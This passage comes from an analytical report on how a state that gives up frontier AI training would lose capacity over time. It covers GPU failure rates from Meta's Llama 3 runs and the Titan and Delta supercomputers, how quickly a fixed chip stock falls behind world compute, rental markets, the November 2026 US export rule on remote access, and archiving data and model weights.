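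The engineers also need enough compute to test ideas. An Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Others only show their value in large runs. A team limited to small models could read about such a method and even reproduce the code, but it could not test whether the method works at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would keep getting better at small runs, as academic laboratories already do, but this is a somewhat different skill from the one a restart requires.

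A team that stays together, trains models below a cap and follows the literature could plausibly absorb 80 to 90 percent of new progress. Engineers who move to companies that adapt existing models for customers would probably absorb about half, because they would keep up with new ways of using and refining models but have little reason to study how others train them from scratch. Researchers in unrelated jobs would absorb almost none. Nobody has measured these shares, and all of them would probably fall as the more experienced people left.

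Even a team that had absorbed nothing in five years could skip the methods that had since been abandoned and learn only the current ones, if anybody was still publishing releases as complete as the one from Abu Dhabi. The academics who imitated AlphaFold 2 and the laboratories that imitated OpenAI learned the new methods in months, but all of them were active in their field at the time. A team coming back from other work would also have to recover its old skills, and until it had recovered some of them, it would struggle to tell which new methods to copy.

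## How fast AI chips physically fail

A state that resumes frontier training needs working chips, but some of the chips it had when it renounced frontier AI will have failed permanently. This loss is the absolute decay of its compute.

### What breaks in a GPU server

Most frontier developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A training server usually holds eight GPUs connected by fast links, each with a processor and its own high-bandwidth memory. The server also needs ordinary processors, network cards, drives, power supplies and cooling. In large runs the GPUs usually work in step, so one fault can stop thousands of them. Meta (2025) reports that hardware faults, in parts such as memory, processing units and network switches, caused over 66 percent of interruptions to its Llama 3 training.

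Many faults do no lasting damage. A control processor can hang until someone reboots the server, and a loose connection may only need reseating. Recent GPUs can work around some defects themselves. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips replace a faulty row of memory with a spare when two bits of stored data flip at once. If no spare is left for that part of the memory, operators may have to reset the GPU, and they replace GPUs that keep reporting the problem.

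A failure reduces a state's stock of GPUs only if operators have to replace the GPU, but most published figures count errors of every kind. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is about four per GPU, yet the cluster spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

### The 9 percent failure rate

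The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips comes from Meta's largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Engineers attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the website Tom's Hardware, scaled these to a year:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

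If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed every year, 62 percent would be left after five years, and the half-life would be a little over seven years. Shilov multiplied the annual rate by three to get a loss of 27 percent in three years. With compounding, the loss is about 25 percent.

The calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip, so the rate is probably too high. Some of the 148 GPU faults were errors in the links between GPUs. One bad chip can also interrupt a run several times before anyone identifies it. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations or similar numerical faults to seven servers.

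*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the interruptions in that later run. The table compares the main causes.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | Later run, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU processor and other general GPU faults | 148 | 50 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 155 |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | not listed | 122 |
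| Software bugs | 54 | 48 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 |
| Corrupted calculations | 6 | 37 |
| Drives | 3 | 30 |
| All causes | 419 | 678 |

The later run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Each server has eight GPUs, so that is about 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Memory and processor faults caused 30 percent of them, so Shilov's method gives an annual failure rate of about 3 percent instead of 9. Some of the faults on internal connections also involved GPUs, and counting all of those would raise the rate to 5 percent. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to fixing particular faults and part to removing misbehaving GPUs quickly. Removing a GPU early reduces interruptions, but the cluster still loses that GPU, at least for a time.

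Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives another common figure, one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. This is not a chip's lifespan either, and it appears to include software bugs and network faults, since dividing the Llama 3 run's total GPU-hours by all 419 interruptions gives almost exactly the same number.

However, a 54-day record from fairly new chips cannot show what happens as they age. Shilov expects more failures after the first year, and the longest published record of a large GPU system supports him.

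### Six years of failures on Titan

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran the Titan supercomputer, which had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 100,000 GPU-years of operation. While Titan was running, the laboratory had to make three rounds of repairs across the machine, two to the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one to their circuit boards.

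Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that for more than two years Titan had about one GPU failure a week, though Oak Ridge had expected one a day. Failures began to increase in July 2015, and at the worst point Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day, each with one GPU. A forecast based on the 2014 failure rate would have put annual losses at about 0.3 percent, but the peak rate was equivalent to 23 percent a year.

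Investigators traced the failures to a manufacturing defect on the card, outside the GPU chip itself. Heat and age determined when the defect caused a failure. Technicians could not easily repair the part, so Oak Ridge replaced whole GPU modules, about 9,500 of them by July 2017. Nvidia used a model based on age, location and exposure to heat to choose which modules to replace. At the peak of the problem, the model correctly predicted over 90 percent of the GPUs that failed.

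Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, examined the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had a double-bit memory error as their first failure and 1,127 lost contact with the server's main processor. The other 15,099 had neither. Losses of contact peaked at around 3.5 years, as did one of two clusters of memory errors.

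Oak Ridge replaced more than twice as many GPUs as had recorded either fault, so it probably removed thousands that still worked. We therefore can't conclude from these numbers that 78 percent of the GPUs would have survived to the end. Survival analysis usually assumes that a GPU removed while it still worked would later have failed at the same rate as similar GPUs that stayed. But Oak Ridge deliberately removed the ones most likely to fail, so an analysis that doesn't correct for this will make Titan's GPUs look more durable than they were.

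The effect of heat is clearer. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, with the cooling unit at the bottom. The estimates in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) imply that GPUs in the bottom cage lasted about 1.9 times as long before losing contact as those in the top cage. A cabinet's place in the room mattered too. *SSH-Net* (2026), a neural-network model of the same data, also shows the highest risk in the top cage for both kinds of failure.

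Titan is the best evidence against using one constant exit rate for chips. A state that renounced frontier AI in 2012 with Titan's GPUs and no replacements would have lost almost none of them in the first two years and a large number in the next three. The chips would probably have failed around the same time, because they shared a design, a supplier and an age. A state with several types of chip would be less likely to lose most of them to one defect.

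### Errors and replacements on Delta

Cui and colleagues studied logs from January 2022 to May 2024 from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with newer GPUs. Their main analysis covers 848 A100 and A40 GPUs in 206 servers. After merging messages about the same fault that repeated within five seconds, they counted 63,253 errors, about 75 per GPU.

A few defective chips produced most of the errors. The largest category, with 38,905 cases, was memory errors that the chip failed to contain. Only four GPUs had such errors, and one of them accounted for 99 percent. The next largest category, with 18,876 cases, can come from bugs in users' programs as well as faulty hardware.

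Double-bit memory errors, which are more likely to indicate lasting damage, affected six of the 848 GPUs, and failed row replacements affected four. Most of these errors occurred while operators were still testing the system, and the operators probably replaced the affected GPUs. Even if they replaced all ten, memory faults would have removed just over 1 percent of the GPUs in more than two years. Cui and colleagues do not report total replacements, so the full rate of permanent loss could be higher.

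Most other faults needed a reset. Servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, and a failed one took 0.3 hours on average to return to service. Networks caused three of the eight system-wide outages, file systems two, maintenance two and a tornado one, and none began with a GPU.

Cui and colleagues found that memory on Delta was more than 30 times as reliable as other GPU hardware, but memory was the largest cause of interruptions in the later Meta run. Part of the difference arises because the Delta comparison leaves out the 38,905 uncontained memory errors. The chips and workloads also differed, so the failure rate for one type of GPU is only a rough guide to the rate for another.

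### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Critics of the AI industry often cite a much shorter lifespan for data-centre GPUs in heavy use, typically one or two years and three at most. Shilov reported this figure in the article that popularised the 9 percent rate. It came from the social-media account Tech Fund, which quoted an anonymous principal architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but found the claim plausible, because modern GPUs use 700 watts or more.

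Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the screenshot of the quotation resembles others from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke points out that this rewards people for sounding certain. The architect also gave a personal estimate rather than citing Google's records of how many GPUs it had replaced.

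Evidence from large fleets contradicts the claim. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Google says some of its own AI chips have run at full utilisation for eight years. Goedecke also cites an anonymous comment that a university cluster lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 percent a year. By his reading of Titan's survival curves, over 95 percent of the GPUs in the coolest cage lasted three years, and between 60 and over 90 percent lasted six, depending on their position in the cage.

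The statements from Amazon and Google don't directly show how long individual GPUs last, because a company can keep a server in service by replacing the GPUs inside it, and neither company has given a replacement rate. But if GPUs lasted three years at most, Amazon would have had to replace every GPU in its older A100 servers by now, many with chips from the last years of A100 production. Companies often replace GPUs after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, which may be why people confuse a short commercial life with a short physical one.

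### Chips that are idle or in storage

After renunciation, few of a state's chips would run as hard as Meta's did. Chips serving civilian customers might be busy for part of the day, and others might sit idle or go into storage.

GPUs that do less work run cooler, and the Titan data suggest that this can extend their life considerably. Early results from 320 H100s on Delta are consistent with this. With average utilisation of about 20 percent, they ran for 4,114 hours between errors, compared with 67 hours for the older GPUs (190 if the worst chips are excluded). Cui and colleagues think that light use is the likely reason, but the H100s were also newer and of a different design. Light use also did not prevent memory faults, as the H100s had already had five failed row replacements.

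Switching a GPU on and off can loosen its contact with the server, because materials expand as they warm and contract as they cool. A GPU under a steady moderate load may therefore last longer than one that alternates between full power and none. Links between GPUs can also produce errors when no job is running.

Storage removes nearly all the heat and electrical stress, but it doesn't prevent damage from moisture, corrosion or poor handling. Batteries run down, and unpowered drives can eventually lose data. Dry, cool, sealed storage should slow most of this. The failure rates above all come from machines in operation, so they are at best a rough upper limit on losses in good storage.

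The larger practical problem is that defects in a stored chip go undetected until someone switches it on. A civilian operator finds faulty GPUs one at a time, while spares are still available, but a state that reopens a warehouse after five years would find them all at once. It would also have to retest the whole cluster. Even when new, the Titan supercomputer failed its first acceptance tests because of solder problems, completing 92 to 93 percent of jobs when the contract required 95 percent, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. A state could reduce this risk by running a sample of the stored servers for a few weeks every year.

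For chips in ordinary civilian service, a permanent loss of 2 to 5 percent a year seems reasonable, which leaves 77 to 90 percent after five years. For chips in good storage, 1 to 3 percent a year is plausible, which leaves 86 to 95 percent, though this range is based mostly on the effects of heat, not on records of stored GPUs. Neither range allows for a shared defect like Titan's. After Oak Ridge replaced half of the GPUs, Zimmer and colleagues put failures among the remaining old ones at about five a day, or 20 percent a year. At that rate, half of them would fail in about three years.

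### Spare parts and software support

Surviving chips are useful for large runs only if technicians can keep complete servers working. If a state loses 5 percent of its GPUs a year at random, 77 percent still work after five years, but only 13 percent of eight-GPU servers have all eight working. If it loses 2 percent a year, 45 percent of servers are still complete after five years. Technicians can move working GPUs from some incomplete servers to complete others, provided they have compatible boards and the skill. The state would then have fewer servers but could use nearly all its working chips.

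New spares become hard to find within a few years. When Titan's GPUs began failing in large numbers, after less than four years of service, Nvidia had already stopped making that model. The laboratory eventually obtained 9,500 replacements, some from old stock and some from new production. But it was a prominent American government customer, and a state without its own chip industry could not count on the same help. Buying spares before or soon after the renunciation would be much safer. A 10 percent reserve would cover two to five years of losses at the rates above.

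Old chips also make large runs less efficient. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of Titan's new GPUs would run for an average of 57 hours between failures, compared with 11 hours on 4,000 old ones and 18.5 hours on an equal mixture. Oak Ridge responded by changing its scheduling software to give the largest jobs the newer GPUs first.

Skilled engineers can make up for some unreliable hardware. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs, with a 1 percent chance of a GPU failure each hour. The job needed 160 spare GPUs if recovery took 40 minutes, but only about 40 spares if it took five minutes. A team out of practice would probably recover more slowly, so losing know-how would also limit what it could do with the surviving chips.

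GPUs also depend on software that their owner cannot fully maintain. Nvidia keeps the source code of its main driver private, and bugs in the chips' built-in software, or firmware, caused some of the failures on Delta. On the later Meta run, a firmware bug put drives into a mode where they could not save data. Normally only the manufacturer can fix such bugs. Manufacturers also stop supporting older chips in new software after some years, so a returning team might have to rewrite parts of current training code to run it.

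A state can protect itself fairly cheaply by archiving a complete set of drivers, firmware and training software known to work together. An isolated cluster could use that set for many years. Connecting the cluster to the internet would be riskier, because nobody would fix newly discovered security flaws.

### Buildings and power connections

The building around the chips usually outlasts them. Titan was an upgrade of an earlier supercomputer, Jaguar. According to The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World’s Largest GPU Supercomputer*, Oak Ridge kept Jaguar's cabinets and cooling system and replaced only the boards and the internal network. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) reports that work began in late 2011 and that Titan was the fastest supercomputer in the world by November 2012. Titan was ten times as powerful as Jaguar, but in daily use it drew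 5 to 6 megawatts, less than the 8.3 Jaguar had needed in a full-power test, so the existing electricity supply was enough.

Goedecke estimates that land, power, cooling and similar items make up 30 to 50 percent of spending on a data centre. A state whose chips had all failed would therefore still have a large part of its original investment, and could install new chips without waiting for a new building or grid connection. It would have to maintain the transformers and cooling equipment in the meantime, and newer chips might need more cooling than the old halls could provide. The grid connection is valuable to other industries, and a government that let a factory take over the power supply might find that supply harder to recover than the building.

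## Ageing chip stocks and access to rented compute

A chip that still works is as fast in its tenth year as in its first. If a state keeps 100,000 working H100s and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months, almost 80 times as many as DeepSeek-R1's training took. They could do the same in 2031, but if other states keep developing frontier AI, that will be only a small part of what a frontier model needs. A state may also rent some of its compute, which the owner can withdraw.

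### How long a chip design stays at the frontier

Epoch AI measured how long developers keep using a chip design for their largest models. It counted a model as frontier if the model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and matched 149 such models to the 14 commercial chip designs used to train them. A design's frontier lifespan runs from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but developers trained only about two frontier models on each, compared with about nine on each newer design.

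Epoch AI treated a chip design as no longer used for frontier training if no frontier model trained on it had come out for seven months, because 95 percent of the gaps between such models were shorter than that. This rule excluded two of the 14 designs, presumably because developers were still using them. Excluding them probably makes lifespans look too short, since longer-lived designs are more likely to still be in use at the time of the count. Delays between the end of training and publication make lifespans look too long, but only by weeks or months. Epoch AI could not identify the chips used to train 24 of 88 frontier models, but only nine of those could have changed the result.

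Five designs are a very small sample. If they were random draws from a stable population, there would be a 94 percent chance (1 − 2 × (1/2)^5) that the true median lifespan lies between the shortest and the longest. So the data support a typical lifespan of between 2.3 and 4.5 years, but only if future chips age as past ones did.

The lifespan also starts when the manufacturer releases the design, not when the state buys the chips. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so with a median lifespan it would leave frontier training in 2026. A state that bought H100s in 2025 and renounced frontier AI at the end of 2026 would hold chips that developers elsewhere were already phasing out of frontier training. However, the lifespan reflects the choices of developers who could buy something better. A state that restarted with only old chips could still train models on them if it accepted higher electricity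 bills and had more machines to synchronise.

### A fixed stock while others keep buying

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

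The estimate covers sales, whereas a state's share depends on all the chips in the world. Applying the same rate to the total is an assumption. It would be exactly right if sales had always grown at one rate and no chips failed. With yearly sales of q × g^t, everything sold up to year t adds up to

K(t) = q × g^t / ln g

so the total grows by the same factor g each year. But sales grew faster in 2023, which left the world with fewer old chips than the formula implies, so the total grew faster than 2.5-fold for a while. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. For the year to mid-2026, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth at 2.6-fold, so the total seems to be settling towards the rate for sales. An older estimate of 3.3-fold, which Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives for the period since 2022, includes the boom year.

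According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world total had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026. This unit counts each chip as the number of H100s with the same computing power. A state with 100,000 H100s then had less than 0.7 percent of the total. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the chip company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's chips alone in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it shipped the equivalent of the state's whole stock every four or five days.

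If the state's chips never fail and it buys no more, its share after t years is its starting share divided by g^t, where g is the yearly growth factor of whatever the stock is measured against. The table shows how much of the starting share is left for several values of g.

| What the stock is measured against | Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World compute, if growth slowed sharply | 1.5 | 67% | 30% | 13% |
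| World compute, at the current rate for sales | 2.5 | 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| World compute, at its 2025 rate | 3 | 33% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 22% | 1.0% | 0.05% |

Physical failures of 5 percent a year would only reduce the 1.0 percent in the second row to 0.8 percent.

The last row uses Li's estimate for inference, which means running a model rather than training it. Inference also affects training, because reinforcement learning requires a great deal of it. Chips have improved faster at running agents than in raw computing power, so an old stock of chips may fall behind faster in this part of training than in the rest.

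Ten-year figures need more caution. At 2.5-fold a year, the world's AI computing power would grow about 9,500-fold in ten years. The 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 drew over 10 gigawatts. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI tripled its power capacity each year and got about four times the computing power, so its chips became roughly a third more efficient annually. Even if efficiency kept improving at that rate for ten years, the world's AI chips would need more than 5,000 gigawatts, more than all the electricity the world now generates. Growth will therefore have to slow. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year after five years, a fixed stock's share of the world total would fall to a little over 0.1 percent of its original level after ten.

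A state's share of the world total also understates what it could do by putting all its chips into one training run, because nobody uses the whole world's compute for one model. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories do not use much of it. But Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site with a hundred thousand H100s would have matched the largest in the world in September 2024, but would have had only a third of the computing power of the largest by June 2025.

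### The dispute over what old chips are worth

In late 2025 investors argued about whether AI chips lose their value within a few years. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 chip reduces annual reported profit by $10,000 if its cost is spread over three years, and by $5,000 if it is spread over six. The investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overestimating how long their chips would remain useful, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

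Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* makes the most detailed version of this argument. Nvidia had said that chips no longer good enough for frontier training would find buyers for inference and other work. Princeton CITP doubts that these buyers could absorb the supply at good prices, since Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-centre products a year and releasing a better chip roughly every year. A data centre with a limited electricity supply would earn more by replacing its old chips than by running them. Anyone buying second-hand chips would also need power, cooling and skilled staff, so the potential buyers were largely the same companies as the sellers. Rental prices fitted the argument. Renting an H100 had once cost over $8 an hour, but by 17 December 2025 it cost about $2.10, and renting an A100 cost $1.35.

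In *What happens to old AI chips?*, Jason Ma (2025) reports a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro. The firm argued that better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that inference often does not need the latest hardware. It also expected strong demand from China.

Evidence from 2026 so far supports the reply. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September that the H100 rental price was $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month, because customers who could not get newer chips were renting old ones. *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that prices for earlier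 generations were as high as they were years ago, or higher.

Rental prices have risen, but measures of the increase differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from only 36 listings, was $3.53. Renting an H100 cost 30 percent more than in December 2025 by the October index, or 56 percent more by the September price, and both prices are far below the old peak. Rental prices don't show what a second-hand chip would sell for.

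Most of the people quoted on either side stand to gain from being believed. Nvidia sells the chips, CoreWeave rents them out, and Burry, a short seller, profits when share prices fall. The September price came from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power. Intrator also chose which contracts to mention on a call with shareholders. The A100 contract's end date shows that a customer expects the chips to keep running, but it doesn't show how much they earn.

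### How a chip can keep its price and leave the frontier

The strong rental market is consistent with Epoch AI's 3.9 years, because price and frontier use depend on different things. An H100's rental price depends on how much computing power it provides and what customers will pay for that power. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When computing power is scarce, its price can rise enough to keep an old chip valuable. In September an H100 rented for about half the price of a B200, a chip from the next generation, so customers still wanted it but thought it less useful.

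Customers who run a finished model can usually split the work across many separate servers, and a server that covers its costs is worth running even if another company's are faster. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, and the resulting model has to compete with models trained on the best hardware available. An owner of H100s could therefore have earned more per chip between December 2025 and September 2026 even as its share of world compute fell by about half.

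A limited electricity supply can speed up the replacement of old chips or delay it. Princeton CITP expected it to push old chips out, while the Tom's Hardware headline cites power constraints as a reason old chips stay profitable. Replacement makes sense if the owner can get new chips and the building can cool them; otherwise, the old chips keep running. If supply catches up with demand, the case for fast depreciation will strengthen again.

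A strong rental market has mixed effects for a state that renounces frontier AI. At $2.74 an hour, 100,000 H100s rented out constantly would bring in about $2.4 billion a year before costs. This would help pay for staff and spare parts, but the state would lose that income on any chips it stored for a possible restart, and the strong market would make it tempting to sell them abroad. If the state later wanted to buy chips back, it would be buying in the same strong market.

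### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

Even frontier AI developers commonly rent compute. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI that was once the largest in the world. A customer who rents can move to newer chips without selling the old ones, so rented compute does not age as an owned stock does. But the owner, or the government that controls the owner's supplies, could end the arrangement.

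Until recently, US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. This allowed a chip rental industry to grow. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how the Singaporean company Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald estimates that remotely accessed and smuggled chips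 together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The United States closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Under the new rule, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would take about five months to perform the operations that went into DeepSeek-R1.

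The rule applies worldwide and covers US-origin chips even inside servers made in other countries. A neutral country with a data centre full of Nvidia chips therefore can't simply take over as host. The rule also covers later changes in use, so a data centre that bought chips for permitted customers may need a licence to transfer them to restricted ones.

BIS released the text only days before the cut-off took effect, but data centres already serving Chinese companies then had 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. An operator that continues without a licence therefore risks its own supply of chips, even if US officials have no access to its site.

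The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each model needs a fixed amount of compute, that would mean losing about half of the company's usable compute. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, though US companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers had already delayed it.

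These forecasts come from unnamed sources in the rule's first week, so they may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Both companies also have other compute and working teams. A renouncing state that relied on foreign data centres for nearly all its compute would be worse off. Meanwhile, Z.AI released an improved version of an existing model, which it says matches models three to four times as large. A working team can make up for some lost compute.

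The rule also affected orders from countries that had not lost their right to use chips. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm sells chip-market data and has argued for years that smuggling to China is extensive, so it has a position in the debate.

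Chips held at home are safer than rented compute, but they still depend on the supplier's government. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already held if they otherwise complied with its rules. The need to say this suggests that US officials think they could require operators to stop. They could enforce that more easily by withholding parts, repairs and software updates than by switching chips off. Possession matters even when chips were smuggled. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, and the new rule does not remove them.

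### Buying chips and securing power again

A state whose chips have aged or whose rental contracts have ended can buy new chips if manufacturers will supply them. When demand exceeds supply, a manufacturer decides how many chips each customer gets and when. A state that cancels its orders gives up its allocation and may not regain it quickly, even if it can pay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. A new customer would have to compete for both with companies that ordered earlier.

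Governments can also decide which customers get chips first. Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register for some American chip sales to China, exports must not take manufacturing capacity away from US customers, and shipments cannot exceed 50 percent of what the product's American customers receive. Even a country with permission to buy may get few chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, almost a year after Washington allowed the sales.

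A state with willing suppliers, however, could recover its share of world compute quickly. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips less than two years old make up 84 percent of the total (1 − 1/2.5²), so a latecomer is at little disadvantage for not having bought older ones. Epoch AI likewise expects two years of shipments to make up a large majority of the total, even if chips never fail. Suppose a state has let its compute shrink to almost nothing and wants 10 percent of the world total one year later. If the total grows from 100 units to 250 in that year, the state needs 25 of the 150 new units, or a sixth of the world's production. If it takes two years, it needs 12 percent of production over that period.

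A large economy could buy a sixth of world production, though it would be expensive. A small state is unlikely to get that much. Rivals might try to prevent the purchases if they saw them coming, and an order that large would be hard to keep secret.

Buildings and electricity add to the delay unless the state has kept them. Finke's figures of 4 to 12 months for building a frontier data centre apply to experienced companies with orders already placed. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in each of two consecutive years, but it was already growing at that speed. For a state with a usable site, a grid connection and willing suppliers, six to twelve months seems a reasonable estimate for getting a large new cluster working. If the state also has to secure a new power supply, one to three years is more plausible. If the countries that control the chip supply refuse to sell, no such estimate is possible.

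### How fast each position weakens

A state that owns its chips and stops buying loses about 60 percent of its remaining share of world compute every year at current growth rates. The loss is gradual and predictable, and happens even though almost all the chips still work. At first the state could still train a model close to the old frontier without anyone's permission, provided the chips are on its own territory. Chips it owns but keeps in a foreign data centre have the same weakness as rented ones, because the host government controls access to the building.

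Continued purchases slow the decline but do not stop it unless they grow. If a state's compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, and it keeps adding as much each year as it did in the last year before the renunciation, it has 64 percent of its original share after one year, 18 percent after three and 4 percent after five. A state that replaces its chips regularly but can't increase its electricity supply does about as well, keeping 53, 15 and 4 percent if chip efficiency rises by a third a year. A civilian AI industry with steady investment would probably be in this range, which would leave the state after five years with about four times the compute share it would have had if it had bought nothing.

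Unlike a state that relies on ageing chips, a state that rents compute and increases its budget with the market loses no share until the contract ends, but it may then lose everything within about three months. If the risk of a cut-off is 10 percent a year, the chance of still having access after five years is 59 percent. This overstates how dependable renting is, because a host is most likely to refuse when the state announces that it is going back to frontier training. Rented compute adds little to a state's ability to resume frontier training if the host would withdraw it at that point. If the host supports the restart, though, renting is the quickest way to begin, since the chips are already running.

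Domestic manufacture is the most durable position, because the state can keep making new chips whatever foreign governments decide. The 64, 18 and 4 percent figures above apply if its factories make the same amount of computing power each year, but there is no relative decline if their output grows as fast as the world's. A state that designs chips but relies on a foreign factory to make them is in a much weaker position. The November rule also tightened US conditions for factories that make advanced chips for designers without approval.

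Very few states could manage the whole process alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China has its own chip designers and factories, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that finds it more exposed than the United States to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions. A factory that cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory must cut its output of finished AI chips once its stocks run out, even if it can make every processor itself.

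## Data, published methods and model weights

A state that stops training can copy its data, written methods and model weights (the models' parameters) onto drives and still have all of them, unchanged, in ten years, whereas chips fail and rental contracts end. At about four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train the largest Abu Dhabi model fill some 60 terabytes, or a few large hard drives, and its 375 billion parameters need less than one terabyte. Unpowered drives eventually lose data, so the state would have to keep several copies and renew them every few years, but the whole archive would still cost less than a single H100.

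Absolute decay is therefore close to zero for a state that takes this trouble. These inputs still lose value, because the data go out of date, some kinds of data stop arriving, and a model that was once among the best in the world falls behind models anyone can download.

### Web pages that disappear or close

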